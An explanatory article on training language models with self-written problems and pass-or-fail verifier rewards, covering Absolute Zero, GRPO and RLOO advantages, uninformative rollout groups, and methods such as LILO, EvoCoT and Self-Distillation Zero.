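# Language models that train on problems they write themselves, with pass-or-fail rewards

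## How a language model trains on problems it writes itself

In self-evolving reinforcement learning, a language model writes its own practice problems, attempts them, and is trained on whether an automatic check accepts its answers. Much of the work concerns programming, mathematics and formal proof, because a computer can check answers in those fields.

A language model is a program that continues a text. Given the words so far, it computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats the process. Models for mathematics and programming usually write out their reasoning before the final answer. Because each draw is random, the same question can lead to different reasoning and different answers.

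### Policies, rewards and verifiers

Reinforcement learning uses trial and reward to train a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each action available in a situation. A language model is a policy in which the situation is the text so far and the action is the next word fragment. A rollout is one complete attempt at a problem, sampled from the model. After a batch of rollouts, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers, often billions, that determine its probabilities) to make high-reward outputs more likely and low-reward outputs less likely. The model doesn't need to see worked solutions, but it must occasionally produce a right answer for the training to reinforce.

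The reward can come from a second neural network that predicts which answers people would prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), a technical report on a family of open models, replaced that network with a function that checks answers, and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. For mathematics, the function compared the model's final answer with the known correct one. For instruction following, a small program tested whether the text met a stated constraint. The reward was 10 points for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, minus a penalty that grew as the model moved away from its starting point.

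A checking procedure of this kind, separate from the model being trained, is called a verifier. The reward is binary, 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one (*Tulu 3* uses 10 instead of 1, which only changes the scale). Because the reward depends only on the answer, a rollout with sound reasoning but a mistake in the last line gets 0, the same as gibberish, and a lucky guess gets 1.

RLVR adjusts the parameters θ to maximise the average reward

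$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^{\star})\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\,r(y, y^{\star})\,\right]$$

where D is a collection of problems x with correct answers y*, π_θ is the policy, y is the policy's answer and r is the reward. With a binary reward, the average on any one problem is simply the probability that the model gets it right, so a higher J means higher accuracy on D. In ordinary RLVR people supply D. In the self-evolving version the model supplies it.

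### One problem through the loop

The loop needs a proposer to write problems and a solver to attempt them. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used a single model for both roles and switched between them by changing the prompt. The proposer and solver can also be separate models, as in the theorem-proving experiments of *CompassPlay* (2026).

A simple example, modelled on one of the task types in *Absolute Zero*, is predicting what a program will output. The prompt shows the proposer a few earlier problems and asks for a different one. The proposer writes a short program that sorts a list and returns the second-smallest item, and provides the input [3, 1, 2]. It does not have to supply the program's output.

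A code executor, which is software that runs other programs, runs this program on this input. The output, 2, becomes the correct answer. If the proposer had chosen the input [3], the program would have crashed because that list has no second item, and the system would have discarded the problem. Zhao and colleagues also discarded programs that called certain risky software packages and programs that gave different outputs on two runs.

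The solver then receives the program and the input, without the output, and makes eight attempts. Suppose three give the answer 2, four give 1 because they skip the sorting and take the second item of the original list, and one gives 3. The verifier compares each answer with the correct output, 2, and assigns a reward of 1 to the three correct attempts and 0 to the other five. The pass rate, the share of attempts that are correct, is 3/8, or 0.375.

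Both roles receive a reward. Each of the solver's rollouts already has one. The proposer's reward depends on the pass rate: under the rule in *Absolute Zero* it is one minus the pass rate, here 0.625, and it falls to zero if all attempts succeed or all fail. The update then makes the three correct rollouts more likely and the five wrong ones less likely, and it shifts the proposer towards the kinds of problem that scored well. (In practice the scoring was a little less tidy than 1 and 0. Zhao and colleagues charged half a point for a wrong answer in the right format and a full point for a malformed one.)

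The problem goes into a store that supplies examples for later prompts, and the cycle starts again. If the solver later succeeds on seven of eight attempts at the same problem, the proposer's reward for it drops to 0.125, and a harder problem brings a higher reward. Zhao and colleagues started their store with a single program that returns its input unchanged.

### Why not use human problems

The practical reason for having a model write its own problems is cost. *Explorer-Zero* (2026), which applies the loop to long tasks in simulated environments, explains that people otherwise have to build the tasks, the starting conditions and the checks. Each task must be achievable but challenging, and each check must be hard for a model to cheat. A 2026 post by Barber and Denain for the research organisation Epoch AI drew on interviews about such tasks with 18 people at start-ups and AI laboratories.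 Several interviewees put the price at $200 to $2,000 per task. At these prices, the roughly 30,000 problems that *Tulu 3* trained on would cost between $6 million and $60 million, although half of them came from existing mathematics sets and were much simpler than what the start-ups sell.

A fixed collection of human-written problems also becomes less useful as the model improves. A model learns nothing from a task it always or never solves, so the interviewees wanted tasks that it solves sometimes, and one suggested dropping a task once the pass rate reaches around 70%. Someone then has to pay for new problems, which a proposer that adjusts to the solver would in principle supply for free.

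Problems that a model writes itself still cost money to train on. Barber and Denain cite an estimate of about $2,400 in computing per task during training, which is more than most of the tasks cost to write. If that estimate is roughly right, training on a bad self-written problem can waste more money than it costs to have a person write a good one.

Zhao and colleagues add a more speculative reason: if AI systems come to exceed human intelligence, they may have little left to learn from problems written by people. Their experiments cannot test this, because the models had between 3 and 14 billion parameters and still failed many problems that people had written.

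### Three procedures that look alike

Writing new problems is easy to confuse with two other ways in which a model can learn from its own output.

One method is to train the model to imitate its own good answers. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave a 6-billion-parameter model questions with known answers and had it write out reasoning for each. They kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on it (trained it to reproduce that text), and repeated the process with the improved model. For the second-smallest problem, this method would keep the three correct rollouts as examples and discard the other five. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, the model answered 72.5% correctly, compared with 73.0% for a fine-tuned model thirty times larger.

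Zelikman and colleagues showed that their procedure approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 or 0, similar to the reward in RLVR. But the set of problems was fixed, and the model stopped improving once it could solve no more of them. The researchers had to add a step in which the model saw the correct answer and wrote reasoning to fit it.

The other is labelling given problems, where people supply questions without answers and the model's most frequent answer, called a pseudo-label, counts as correct. A pseudo-label can be wrong. In the toy problem, four of the eight attempts ended in 1 and only three in 2, so a vote would label 1 as correct and training would reinforce the mistake. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction between systems that train a proposer and a solver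 against a fixed verifier and systems that train a solver and its judge on a fixed dataset.

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) lists the reward formulas of several systems side by side. In *Absolute Zero*, the solver earns its reward by matching the output of a code executor. In R-Zero, which also needs no human-written problems, the solver earns its reward by matching the majority vote among the model's own answers to a question it wrote. Both are described as training without data, but only *Absolute Zero* checks answers against something outside the model. For tasks that no program can check, *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge alongside the problem writer and the solver.

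### Where the idea comes from

The arrangement is older than its use with language models. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, trained two versions of one agent, named Alice and Bob, in simulated worlds such as small mazes. Alice sets a task by doing it, for instance by walking to a switch and turning off the light. Bob must then undo the change or, where the world can return to its starting state, repeat it. The rewards depend on time:

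$$R_B = -\gamma\, t_B, \qquad R_A = \gamma \max(0,\; t_B - t_A)$$

Here t_A and t_B are the times that Alice and Bob take, and γ is a scaling factor. If Alice needs 5 steps and Bob needs 12, Alice receives a reward of 7γ. The reward grows with each step Bob takes and shrinks with each step Alice takes, so Alice does best by choosing the simplest task that Bob cannot yet do.

An experiment in a corridor of 25 positions showed why the task-setter, Alice, needs training too. When Alice moved at random, the tasks helped Bob at first but hindered Bob later, because random steps never produced a long journey to practise on.

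In the same year, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaZero, a program that began with random play and knew only the rules. It played both sides of each game and received a score of −1, 0 or +1 for the final position, according to the rules. It overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised processors, and the fully trained version lost none of a hundred games against it. Yu and colleagues say this success inspired the recent work on language models.

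*Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better* (2022) used programming puzzles in which the problem is a checking function f, and a solution is any function g for which f(g(x), x) is true. A language model can write new puzzles in this form, and running the code shows whether a solution works. *Absolute Zero* (2025) combined model-written problems and a code executor with reinforcement learning for both the proposer and the solver. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) lists later variants that draw questions from documents, use a few human examples as a guide, or give the solver software tools.

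### How the loop differs from a two-player game

Papers often call the loop self-play, a term that suggests a game like chess. In the slides that accompany their paper, Liu and colleagues object to the term. They say the loop is not zero-sum, has no Nash equilibrium (a state in which neither side gains by changing its strategy alone), and is closer to an automatic curriculum.

The first part of the objection holds, with exceptions. In chess, one side's win is the other's loss, and the two scores add up to zero. Under the *Absolute Zero* rule, the solver's average score and the proposer's reward add up to one whenever the solver succeeds at least once, so one role still gains what the other loses. In the toy problem, the solver averages 0.375 and the proposer earns 0.625. The exception is a pass rate of zero. A chess player benefits from a position that the opponent cannot save, but a proposer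 earns nothing for a problem that is never solved. R-Zero differs further from chess because its proposer reward is highest at a pass rate of one half, so below that point both roles gain when the solver improves.

*Absolute Zero* trains the same parameters on both rewards, maximising the proposer's reward plus a weighted share of the solver's. In chess, by contrast, the two players' scores always add up to zero, so training could not increase their sum.

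A larger difference is that the rules of chess determine which positions can arise and who has won, so no player can write a defective game. In the version where Bob repeats Alice's task, Alice has already proved the task possible by doing it, and *Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Robotic Manipulation through Automatic Task Generation* (2024) points out that Bob can learn from her recorded path even after failing. But a language model can write a problem without showing that it can be solved, and the problem may have no answer, or several. Much of the appeal of code is that it avoids the ambiguity of plain English, where "the second-smallest item of [1, 1, 2]" could mean 1 or 2. The sorting program returns 1 every time.

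Even a problem that passes every check may be useless for training. *CompassPlay* notes that a verifier checks whether a solution is correct, not how much the solver would learn from practising on the problem. A proposer could ask for the second-smallest item in a list, then the third-smallest, then the fourth-smallest and so on, using ever longer lists, and the executor would accept every problem.

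## Why pass-or-fail rewards often teach nothing

A solver learns nothing from a problem that it always or never solves, because the usual training methods compare its attempts at the same problem with one another. If the attempts all pass or all fail, the differences between their rewards are zero.

### Scoring a rollout against its group

A common method of this kind is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces to the DeepSeekMath paper. GRPO samples a group of G rollouts on each problem and gives each rollout a group-relative advantage:

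$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the G rewards spread around their mean. Training makes a rollout's text more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the effect is stronger the further the advantage is from zero.

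In the second-smallest-item problem, three of the eight attempts were correct. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77.

RLOO, or REINFORCE leave-one-out, compares each rollout with the average of the others and does not divide by the standard deviation:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

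*Back to Basics* (2024) took this formula from earlier work by Kool and colleagues and applied it to language models. In the same example, a correct attempt gets 1 − 2/7, or about +0.71, and a wrong one gets 0 − 3/7, or about −0.43.

Now suppose all eight attempts fail. Under RLOO, each advantage is 0 − 0 = 0. The GRPO formula becomes 0/0, which is undefined, and *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes that standard implementations then set the advantage to zero. The advantages are also zero if all eight succeed. *ExTra* (2026) gives a short proof that the rewards from such an uninformative group contribute nothing to the update. If the training also includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, only that penalty still acts on the solver.

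Punishing wrong answers doesn't help. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, gave −1 instead of 0 for a wrong answer, but eight rewards of −1 are as equal as eight rewards of 0. (In a mixed group the change makes no difference either, because GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the spread.)

### How often a group is uninformative

Let p be the solver's true pass rate on a problem, and assume that the rollouts are independent. The probability that all G succeed is p multiplied by itself G times, and the probability that all G fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself G times. Both cannot happen at once, so the probability of an uninformative group is their sum:

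$$P(\text{uninformative}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

With 16 rollouts and a pass rate of 1%, the probability that all the rollouts get the same reward is 0.99¹⁶ plus a negligible term, or about 85%. It is also about 85% at a pass rate of 99%, because the formula is symmetric in passes and failures. At a pass rate of 50%, it is 2 × 0.5¹⁶, or 1 in 32,768.

| True pass rate | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
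|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 94% |
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 5% or 95% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% | practically 0% |

Problems become easier for the model as it trains. Yu, Zhang and colleagues found that the share of problems on which every rollout succeeded kept rising during their run. Generating these rollouts takes as much compute as generating any others, but they contribute zero to the update, which averages over a batch of problems. As more problems in the batch contribute zero, the update gets smaller and noise makes up a larger share of it.

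A long run of failures doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. SOAR, a method that rewards a proposer for the solver's measured progress, starts from problems with no success in 128 attempts. A problem with a pass rate as high as 2.3% would still produce such a run about 5% of the time, since (1 − 0.023)¹²⁸ ≈ 0.05. At that rate, about three in ten groups of 16 attempts would contain a success. But the true rate could also be zero, and 128 failures aren't enough to tell which is the case.

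### The weight of a lone success

When only one of 16 rollouts solves a hard problem, GRPO gives that rollout a very large advantage. The mean reward is 1/16 and the standard deviation is √15/16, so the success gets √15, or about +3.87, and each of the 15 failures gets −1/√15, or about −0.26. (This standard deviation divides by 16; dividing by 15 instead gives +3.75 and −0.25.) In an evenly split group, each success would get +1.

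RLOO is less extreme than GRPO. It gives a lone success +1 and each failure −0.07, compared with about ±0.53 in an evenly split group. GRPO is more extreme because it divides by the standard deviation, which is small when nearly all rollouts agree. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists this among GRPO's biases.

The large advantage is useful if the rollout contains a sound solution that the solver rarely finds. But the verifier checks only the answer, so a lucky guess gets the same +3.87, as does a wrong answer that the verifier accepts by mistake. If a verifier accepts 1% of wrong answers, then on a problem the solver can't solve, about 15% of its groups of 16 will contain at least one false success, and it will learn only from those groups. On an easy problem, a correct answer rejected for its unexpected format gets −3.87 if the other 15 are accepted. Yu, Zhang and colleagues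 reduced this kind of error by rewriting their mathematics problems so that every answer was a whole number.

*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) further increases the advantage of rare correct answers on hard problems because finding them takes a lot of computation. This seems reasonable for mathematics problems with known answers, but riskier for problems that a model has written itself, where a lone success may mean that the problem or its answer is wrong.

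### One verdict for thousands of tokens

Even when a group contains both passes and failures, the rewards give only crude information. *Self-Distillation Zero* (He, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) points out that a binary reward does not show which steps of the reasoning were sound. GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token (word fragment) in a rollout, so if a mistake in the last line makes the rollout fail, training also makes the sound steps before it less likely.

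A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information about a rollout, which could run to 20,480 tokens in the *DAPO* experiments. If the solver succeeds 1% of the time, the result is so predictable that it carries only about 0.08 bits on average. Errors in crediting individual steps partly cancel over many rollouts, because sound steps turn up more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, but this takes a lot of sampling.

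### Sampling more, and discarding what is uninformative

The most direct remedy is a larger group. At a pass rate of 1%, a group needs 69 rollouts before it is more likely than not to contain a success, and at 0.1% it needs 693. Compute grows in proportion to group size, and on easy problems most of the extra rollouts add little. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) therefore gives harder problems more rollouts than easy ones.

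*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes several ways to avoid some of this wasted computation. One method uses a problem's past results to predict when its next group of rollouts will be uninformative, and skips that group before sampling it. Another stores problems that recently gave mixed results and samples new rollouts on them.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues use a simpler filter, which they call dynamic sampling. They sample 16 rollouts per problem, discard problems whose rollouts all succeed or all fail, and continue until they have a batch of 512 problems. Every problem in the batch therefore gives the model something to learn from.

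The researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and tested it on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. Ordinary GRPO reached 30%. Four other changes to the training raised this to 42%, and then adding dynamic sampling raised it to 50%. That last gain of eight points equals between two and three problems, although the scores are averages over 32 attempts at the test. Because the changes were added one after another, the experiment doesn't show how much dynamic sampling would achieve alone.

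The filter requires more rollouts for each update. If every problem in the pool had a pass rate of 1%, training would need almost seven groups, or about 108 rollouts, for each group it kept. Yu, Zhang and colleagues report, however, that their total training time hardly changed. In their set-up, the longest rollouts determined how long each round of sampling took, and the model needed fewer updates to reach the same accuracy.

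*Reinforce-Ada* argues that this kind of filter mostly throws away hard problems. Every problem gets the same 16 rollouts, so one with a low pass rate usually produces an uninformative group and drops out, and training concentrates on problems of middling difficulty. The objection is fair to the extent that the filter doesn't make hard problems any easier to learn from. But the discarded groups would have contributed nothing anyway, and dropping them makes better use of the problems that already provide a signal.

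### Choosing problems by the variance of their rewards

A filter that removes only pass rates of exactly 0 and 1 treats a problem solved once in 16 attempts like one solved eight times. Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *LILO*, rank problems instead. Their score, which they call learnability, is the variance of the binary reward:

$$\operatorname{Var}(r) = p(1-p)$$

LILO scores each problem by p(1 − p), where p is the model's pass rate on that problem. The score peaks at 0.25 when the pass rate is one half and falls to about 0.01 when it is 1% or 99%. Before each update, LILO takes four times as many problems as it needs, has the model attempt each one eight times to estimate p, and trains on the quarter with the highest scores.

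A mathematical upper bound on improvement supports this choice. For a small update in the direction that raises the average reward, the improvement is roughly proportional to the squared size of the gradient (the vector that specifies how to change each parameter). Foster and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions and for methods such as RLOO, this squared size cannot exceed the variance of the reward multiplied by another factor. Problems whose rewards barely vary can therefore teach the model very little.

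The bound does not guarantee that problems with high variance teach much. Foster and colleagues give the counterexample of asking whether a coin just came up heads or tails. A solver that guesses is right half the time, so the question gets the top score, but the solver can't learn anything from it. In the abstract of the conference version, they claim to have proved that LILO maximises the expected improvement, which is stronger than what the theorem shows.

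The argument is weaker still for GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the variance from the bound. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) derives another bound for GRPO that does favour evenly split groups. The two results differ because the first analysis uses the squares of the advantages and the second uses their absolute values. In any group with both successes and failures, the squares add up to the group size, G. The absolute values add up to 16 in an evenly split group of 16, but to only 7.7 when the group has a single success.

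The experiments used models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, trained with GRPO, PPO (an older method in which a second network estimates the expected reward) or VinePPO (which estimates it with extra rollouts started partway through a solution). MATH and ORZ57K are collections of mathematics problems, and GSM8K contains easier, school-level ones.

| Method | Training problems | Test accuracy without LILO | With LILO | Reduction in updates needed |
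|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | MATH | 19.1% | 21.8% | 2.5 times |
| PPO | GSM8K | 51.1% | 53.2% | 1.9 times |
| VinePPO | MATH | 22.8% | 24.9% | 3.2 times |
| VinePPO | GSM8K | 53.2% | 55.9% | 3.3 times |
| GRPO | ORZ57K | 35.5% | 37.1% | 1.5 times |

The last column shows the reduction in updates needed to reach the ordinary method's best accuracy. The reduction in time is smaller because the extra attempts make each update slower. With PPO, they raised the time per update from 220 to 280 seconds, so 2.5 times fewer updates means finishing in about half the time. VinePPO already samples so many rollouts that the extra eight per problem added only 50 seconds to an update that took 2,000.

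Eight attempts also give only a rough estimate of a problem's pass rate. If the true rate is 5%, all eight attempts will fail 66% of the time, giving the problem a score of zero, so LILO will often skip problems that the solver is just beginning to solve.

Suitable problems also ran short on GSM8K. As VinePPO's accuracy on the training problems approached 95%, Foster and colleagues had to search through eight times as many problems as they needed, up from four times. In another test, they took a model that had already been through extensive reinforcement learning and trained it further on problems from the same dataset that still scored highly. There were enough of these problems, but the model barely improved.

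### Starting from part of a solution

Another approach makes a hard problem temporarily easier. *EvoCoT* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses problems on which all eight of the solver's rollouts fail but whose final answers are known. As in *STaR*, the model sees the correct answer and writes reasoning to fit it. The researchers keep this reasoning only if the model arrives at the same answer when given the problem and the reasoning.

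Training begins with the complete reasoning in the prompt, so the solver has little left to do. It then removes the reasoning steps one at a time, from last to first, until only the problem remains. The reward is pass-or-fail throughout. With most of the solution given, the solver should sometimes solve a problem that it otherwise almost never solves, so that its groups of attempts contain both passes and failures to learn from.

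Compared with GRPO, accuracy on the training problems rose from 84.6% to 89.1% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 68.2% to 89.9% for R1-Qwen-1.5B. The second gain is less certain because the GRPO-trained R1-Qwen-1.5B scored 55.7% on the MATH training problems but 89.4% on the MATH test, and a model would not normally do so much worse on problems it had trained on. For the two weaker models, Llama3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B, accuracy on the training problems fell slightly. Averaged over six mathematics tests, each of the four models scored about 1 to 2 points higher than with GRPO.

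Some of the problems called "unsolved" here would probably have produced successes under ordinary GRPO with a few more rollouts. By the same 95% calculation as before, eight failures in a row are compatible with a true pass rate of up to 31%.

The method also stopped helping after one or two rounds, and Llama3.1-8B got worse in the third. Liu, Li and colleagues found that in some of the problems that remained unsolved, the model rejected the given answer or attached it to reasoning that didn't lead to it. About 10% of the unsolved problems had a wrong answer in the dataset. The method requires eight extra reasoning attempts for each hard problem, repeated training on the shortened versions, and a correct final answer to start from.

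### Turning a verdict into a target for each token

Self-Distillation Zero (He et al.) addresses the lack of information within a rollout. It uses one model as both a generator, which answers a problem, and a reviser, which receives that answer along with whether it was right and writes a new version.

The first phase trains the model to revise its answers. The model samples answers to a set of problems, and the verifier marks each one. If an answer is wrong, the model is told so and prompted to start again, and if it is right, the model is prompted to rephrase it. He et al. kept 6,000 examples in which the revision was correct and fine-tuned the model on them.

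In the second phase, the generator writes one answer to each problem. The reviser, with that answer and its verdict in the prompt, then computes a probability for each possible next token at every position in the answer. Training moves the generator's probabilities towards the reviser's. A failed attempt therefore gives the generator a target at every token, even without a successful attempt for comparison. In an analysis of 200 responses, the two roles' predictions disagreed on only a small fraction of the tokens in wrong answers. In the example that He and colleagues show, these tokens belonged to the faulty argument.

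Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average score on eight mathematics and programming tests rose from 49.8% to 60.3%, compared with 53.1% under GRPO. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct's average rose from 41.1% to 51.5%, compared with 44.8% under GRPO. Most of the improvement came from the first phase, which alone raised the averages to 57.6% and 50.3%. The evidence for the token-level targets is therefore weaker than the overall gains suggest, although the second phase also cut the length of the answers by about half.

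The comparison with GRPO (specifically the *DAPO* version) allowed one pass through the problems, and He and colleagues acknowledge that GRPO may gain from more passes. They matched the methods by the number of responses generated. The first phase needs several responses per problem because many revisions fail, and the second needs one. Both models in the main experiments write fairly short answers. When a related method was applied to a model that writes long, exploratory reasoning, the model got worse at competition mathematics.

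The reviser is told that an answer is wrong, but it may be unable to correct it, and in the second phase nothing checks the tokens to which it gives high probability. The first phase keeps only revisions that succeed, so a problem that the model can't solve even on a second try adds nothing to the reviser's training.

### The missing problem

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) tested what happens when the solver never succeeds. In its puzzle, ten branches of ten points each spread from a centre. The solver gets a list of the connections between points and must write out the path from the centre to a given end point. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct produced no correct path during training.

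Four training methods stayed at zero, including VinePPO and two others designed to get more out of rare rewards. VinePPO scores each step by how much it raises the success rate of later rollouts, so if no rollout succeeds, every step scores zero. One of the other methods can use a stronger model to judge the steps, but even when that model gave non-zero scores about half of the time, the solver ended up repeating characters. With all four methods, the solver learned a smaller puzzle, with three branches of three points, which it could already solve about 20% of the time.

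Prakash and Buvanesh then changed the data instead of the training method. They mixed in an equal number of puzzles with five branches of five points, and the solver learned to solve the large ones. Easier puzzles did not always help. When the added puzzles had two branches of five points, the solver learned to try two branches and give up. When they had five branches of two points, it learned to look up the answer without searching. In both cases it solved the easy half of the data and none of the hard half. A mixture of all four sizes worked, so they did not need to know in advance which size would help.

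This result comes from one small model on one artificial task, with only five rollouts per puzzle, and it may not carry over to mathematics or programming. But it shows that selection can't produce a useful problem that the dataset lacks. If the dataset had contained only the large puzzles, without the five-branch puzzle that the solver needed, dynamic sampling would have discarded every group and never filled a batch, and LILO would have given every puzzle a score of zero.

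Prakash and Buvanesh could produce it because a short program generates these puzzles at any size. Most subjects have no such simple way to set difficulty, and Foster and colleagues leave writing new problems at the right level to future work. A proposer is meant to write those problems. The solver must be able to solve them sometimes, and what it learns must carry over to the problems it can't solve. That happened with puzzles that had five branches of five points, but not with those that had two branches.

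## Turning the model's proposals into problems that can be checked

The difficulty of a self-written problem matters only once the problem has a correct answer, which the training system has to find without relying on the model's own answer. Zhao and colleagues make every problem a question about a short Python program, so that a code executor can supply the correct answer.

### Three questions about one program

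Each problem in *Absolute Zero* comes from a triplet (p, i, o): a program p, an input i, and the output o = p(i). The solver receives part of the triplet and must produce the rest.

In a deduction task, such as the second-smallest-item problem with the input [3, 1, 2], the solver predicts the output. The verifier compares values instead of text, so 1/2 and 0.5 count as the same answer.

In an abduction task, the solver is given the program and the output, here 2, and must find an input that produces it. Many lists produce 2, so the verifier runs the program on the solver's list and checks whether the result is 2. It accepts [5, 2, 1] as well as the proposer's original input, [3, 1, 2]. Zhao and colleagues found that answers to abduction tasks lengthened the most during training, because the solver tried one input after another until the output matched.

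In an induction task, the solver writes the program. The proposer takes an existing program from the store and writes several new inputs for it, plus a short message to help the solver. The executor computes the outputs. The solver receives the message and half of the input–output pairs. Its program must also give the right outputs for the other half, so a program that merely lists the visible answers will fail.

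In one published example, the program replaces each digit from 0 to 4 according to a fixed table and adds up the results. For example, [1, 2, 3] gives 4 and [4, 1] gives 7. The five visible pairs are enough to reconstruct the whole table if the solver guesses that the program replaces digits and adds them. Infinitely many programs fit any finite set of examples, so the pairs alone can't establish that this guess is right. The message is supposed to narrow the choice, but in this example it contains only the information that there is a rule to find. The system does not check whether a message is helpful, or even true.

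### Building up a store of problems

Before training, the model builds on the single starting program, the identity function, until the store holds 256 valid triplets. Zhao and colleagues say the model could start without that program. They also tried starting from LeetCode, a collection of programming exercises written by people. Programming scores were higher at first but levelled off at about the same point, and mathematics scores ended up lower.

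During training, each prompt for a deduction or abduction task includes six example triplets drawn at random from the store. Every valid proposal enters the store, whether or not it earned a reward, so a problem that the solver always or never solves can still serve as an example for later proposals. Each batch needs 64 valid problems for each task type. If the proposer produces fewer, the rest come from older problems in the store.

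The system checks each proposal for crashes, banned modules and outputs that differ between two runs. The banned modules include one that can start other programs and several whose results change from run to run, such as those for random numbers and dates.

Two runs can't prove that a program always gives the same output. If a program returns an unusual value 1% of the time, its two outputs will match in about 98% of tests (0.99² + 0.01²). More realistically, a program might turn a set of words into a list. Python can order the words differently each time it starts, but both test runs happen in the same session, so the outputs match. The stored answer then depends on an order that the solver can't predict.

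### Rewards for two roles and three tasks

The proposer loses a full point if its proposal fails any of the three checks, the same penalty as for a badly formatted answer. It earns 0 for a valid problem that the solver never solves.

The system estimates each new problem's pass rate from eight attempts, but the published settings list only one rollout per problem for the solver's own update. The solver then has no group of attempts at the same problem to compare, so the method, a variant of an algorithm called REINFORCE++, compares each reward with others in the batch:

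$$A = \frac{r - \mu_{\text{task, role}}}{\sigma_{\text{task, role}}}$$

Here r is the reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for the same task type and role. Three task types and two roles make six separate baselines. With a single baseline, a score would reflect the difficulty of the task as well as the quality of the output. When the pass rate comes from eight attempts, a proposal can receive at most 7/8, while a correct solution receives 1, so a good proposal would score lower than an ordinary correct answer. Likewise, if output prediction were the easiest task, most of its rollouts would score above the common average.

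Comparing rewards across problems means that an impossible problem no longer gives an advantage of zero. Suppose the solver gets half of 64 output predictions right, for 1 point each, and the other half wrong but in the right format, for −0.5 each. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.75, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1, even if the problem was impossible. Every well-formatted answer to an impossible problem gets the same −1, so over many rollouts the effects cancel out, and the problem adds noise to the training but no useful direction.

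### What the training achieved

The table shows each model's scores before and after training, in percent. The programming score averages three tests and the mathematics score averages six. The combined score is the mean of the two.

| Starting model | Programming | Mathematics | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Coder | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 |
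| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 | 39.8 → 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 |

The gains in mathematics are more surprising, because the models practised only on questions about programs. Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's accuracy rose on all six mathematics tests. On AIME 2024, with one attempt at each problem, the model solved six of the 30 problems (20.0%), up from two (6.7%).

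Zhao and colleagues emphasise that *Absolute Zero* scored 50.4% when it started from Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, 1.8 points more than Open-Reasoner-Zero, the previous best model of this size and kind. Open-Reasoner-Zero trained on 57,000 problems selected by people. But it started from the plain Qwen2.5-7B, and from there *Absolute Zero* reached 46.8%, against Open-Reasoner-Zero's 48.6%. The record is therefore partly due to the choice of starting model. Still, training on self-written problems came notably close to training on problems selected by people. Qwen's own instruction-tuned version of the 7B model scored 46.7%.

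Another of their comparisons needs a similar correction. Six models that trained on human-selected programming problems gained only 0.65 points in mathematics on average, against 10.9 and 15.2 points for the two 7B models in the table, which trained on problems they wrote themselves. But four of the six started from instruction-tuned models, which had less room to improve; Qwen's already scored 37.0% in mathematics. The two that started from Qwen2.5-7B-Coder gained 3.6 and 4.6 points. Compared with those two, training on self-written problems still produced a gain three to four times as large, rather than twenty times.

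The combined gains of the Coder models grow with size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. All of this growth comes from mathematics. In programming, the largest and smallest models gained about the same. The 14B model also began with a lower mathematics score than the 7B model, which left more room for improvement. Three sizes from one family are too few to show that the trend would hold for much larger models.

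To find out which parts of the method mattered, Zhao and colleagues removed them one at a time, using the plain Qwen2.5-7B.

| Version | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 39.8% |
| Deduction tasks only | 43.3% |
| Deduction and abduction, no induction | 43.8% |
| No past problems in the proposer's prompts | 43.8% |
| Solver trained, proposer untrained | 45.4% |
| Full method | 46.8% |

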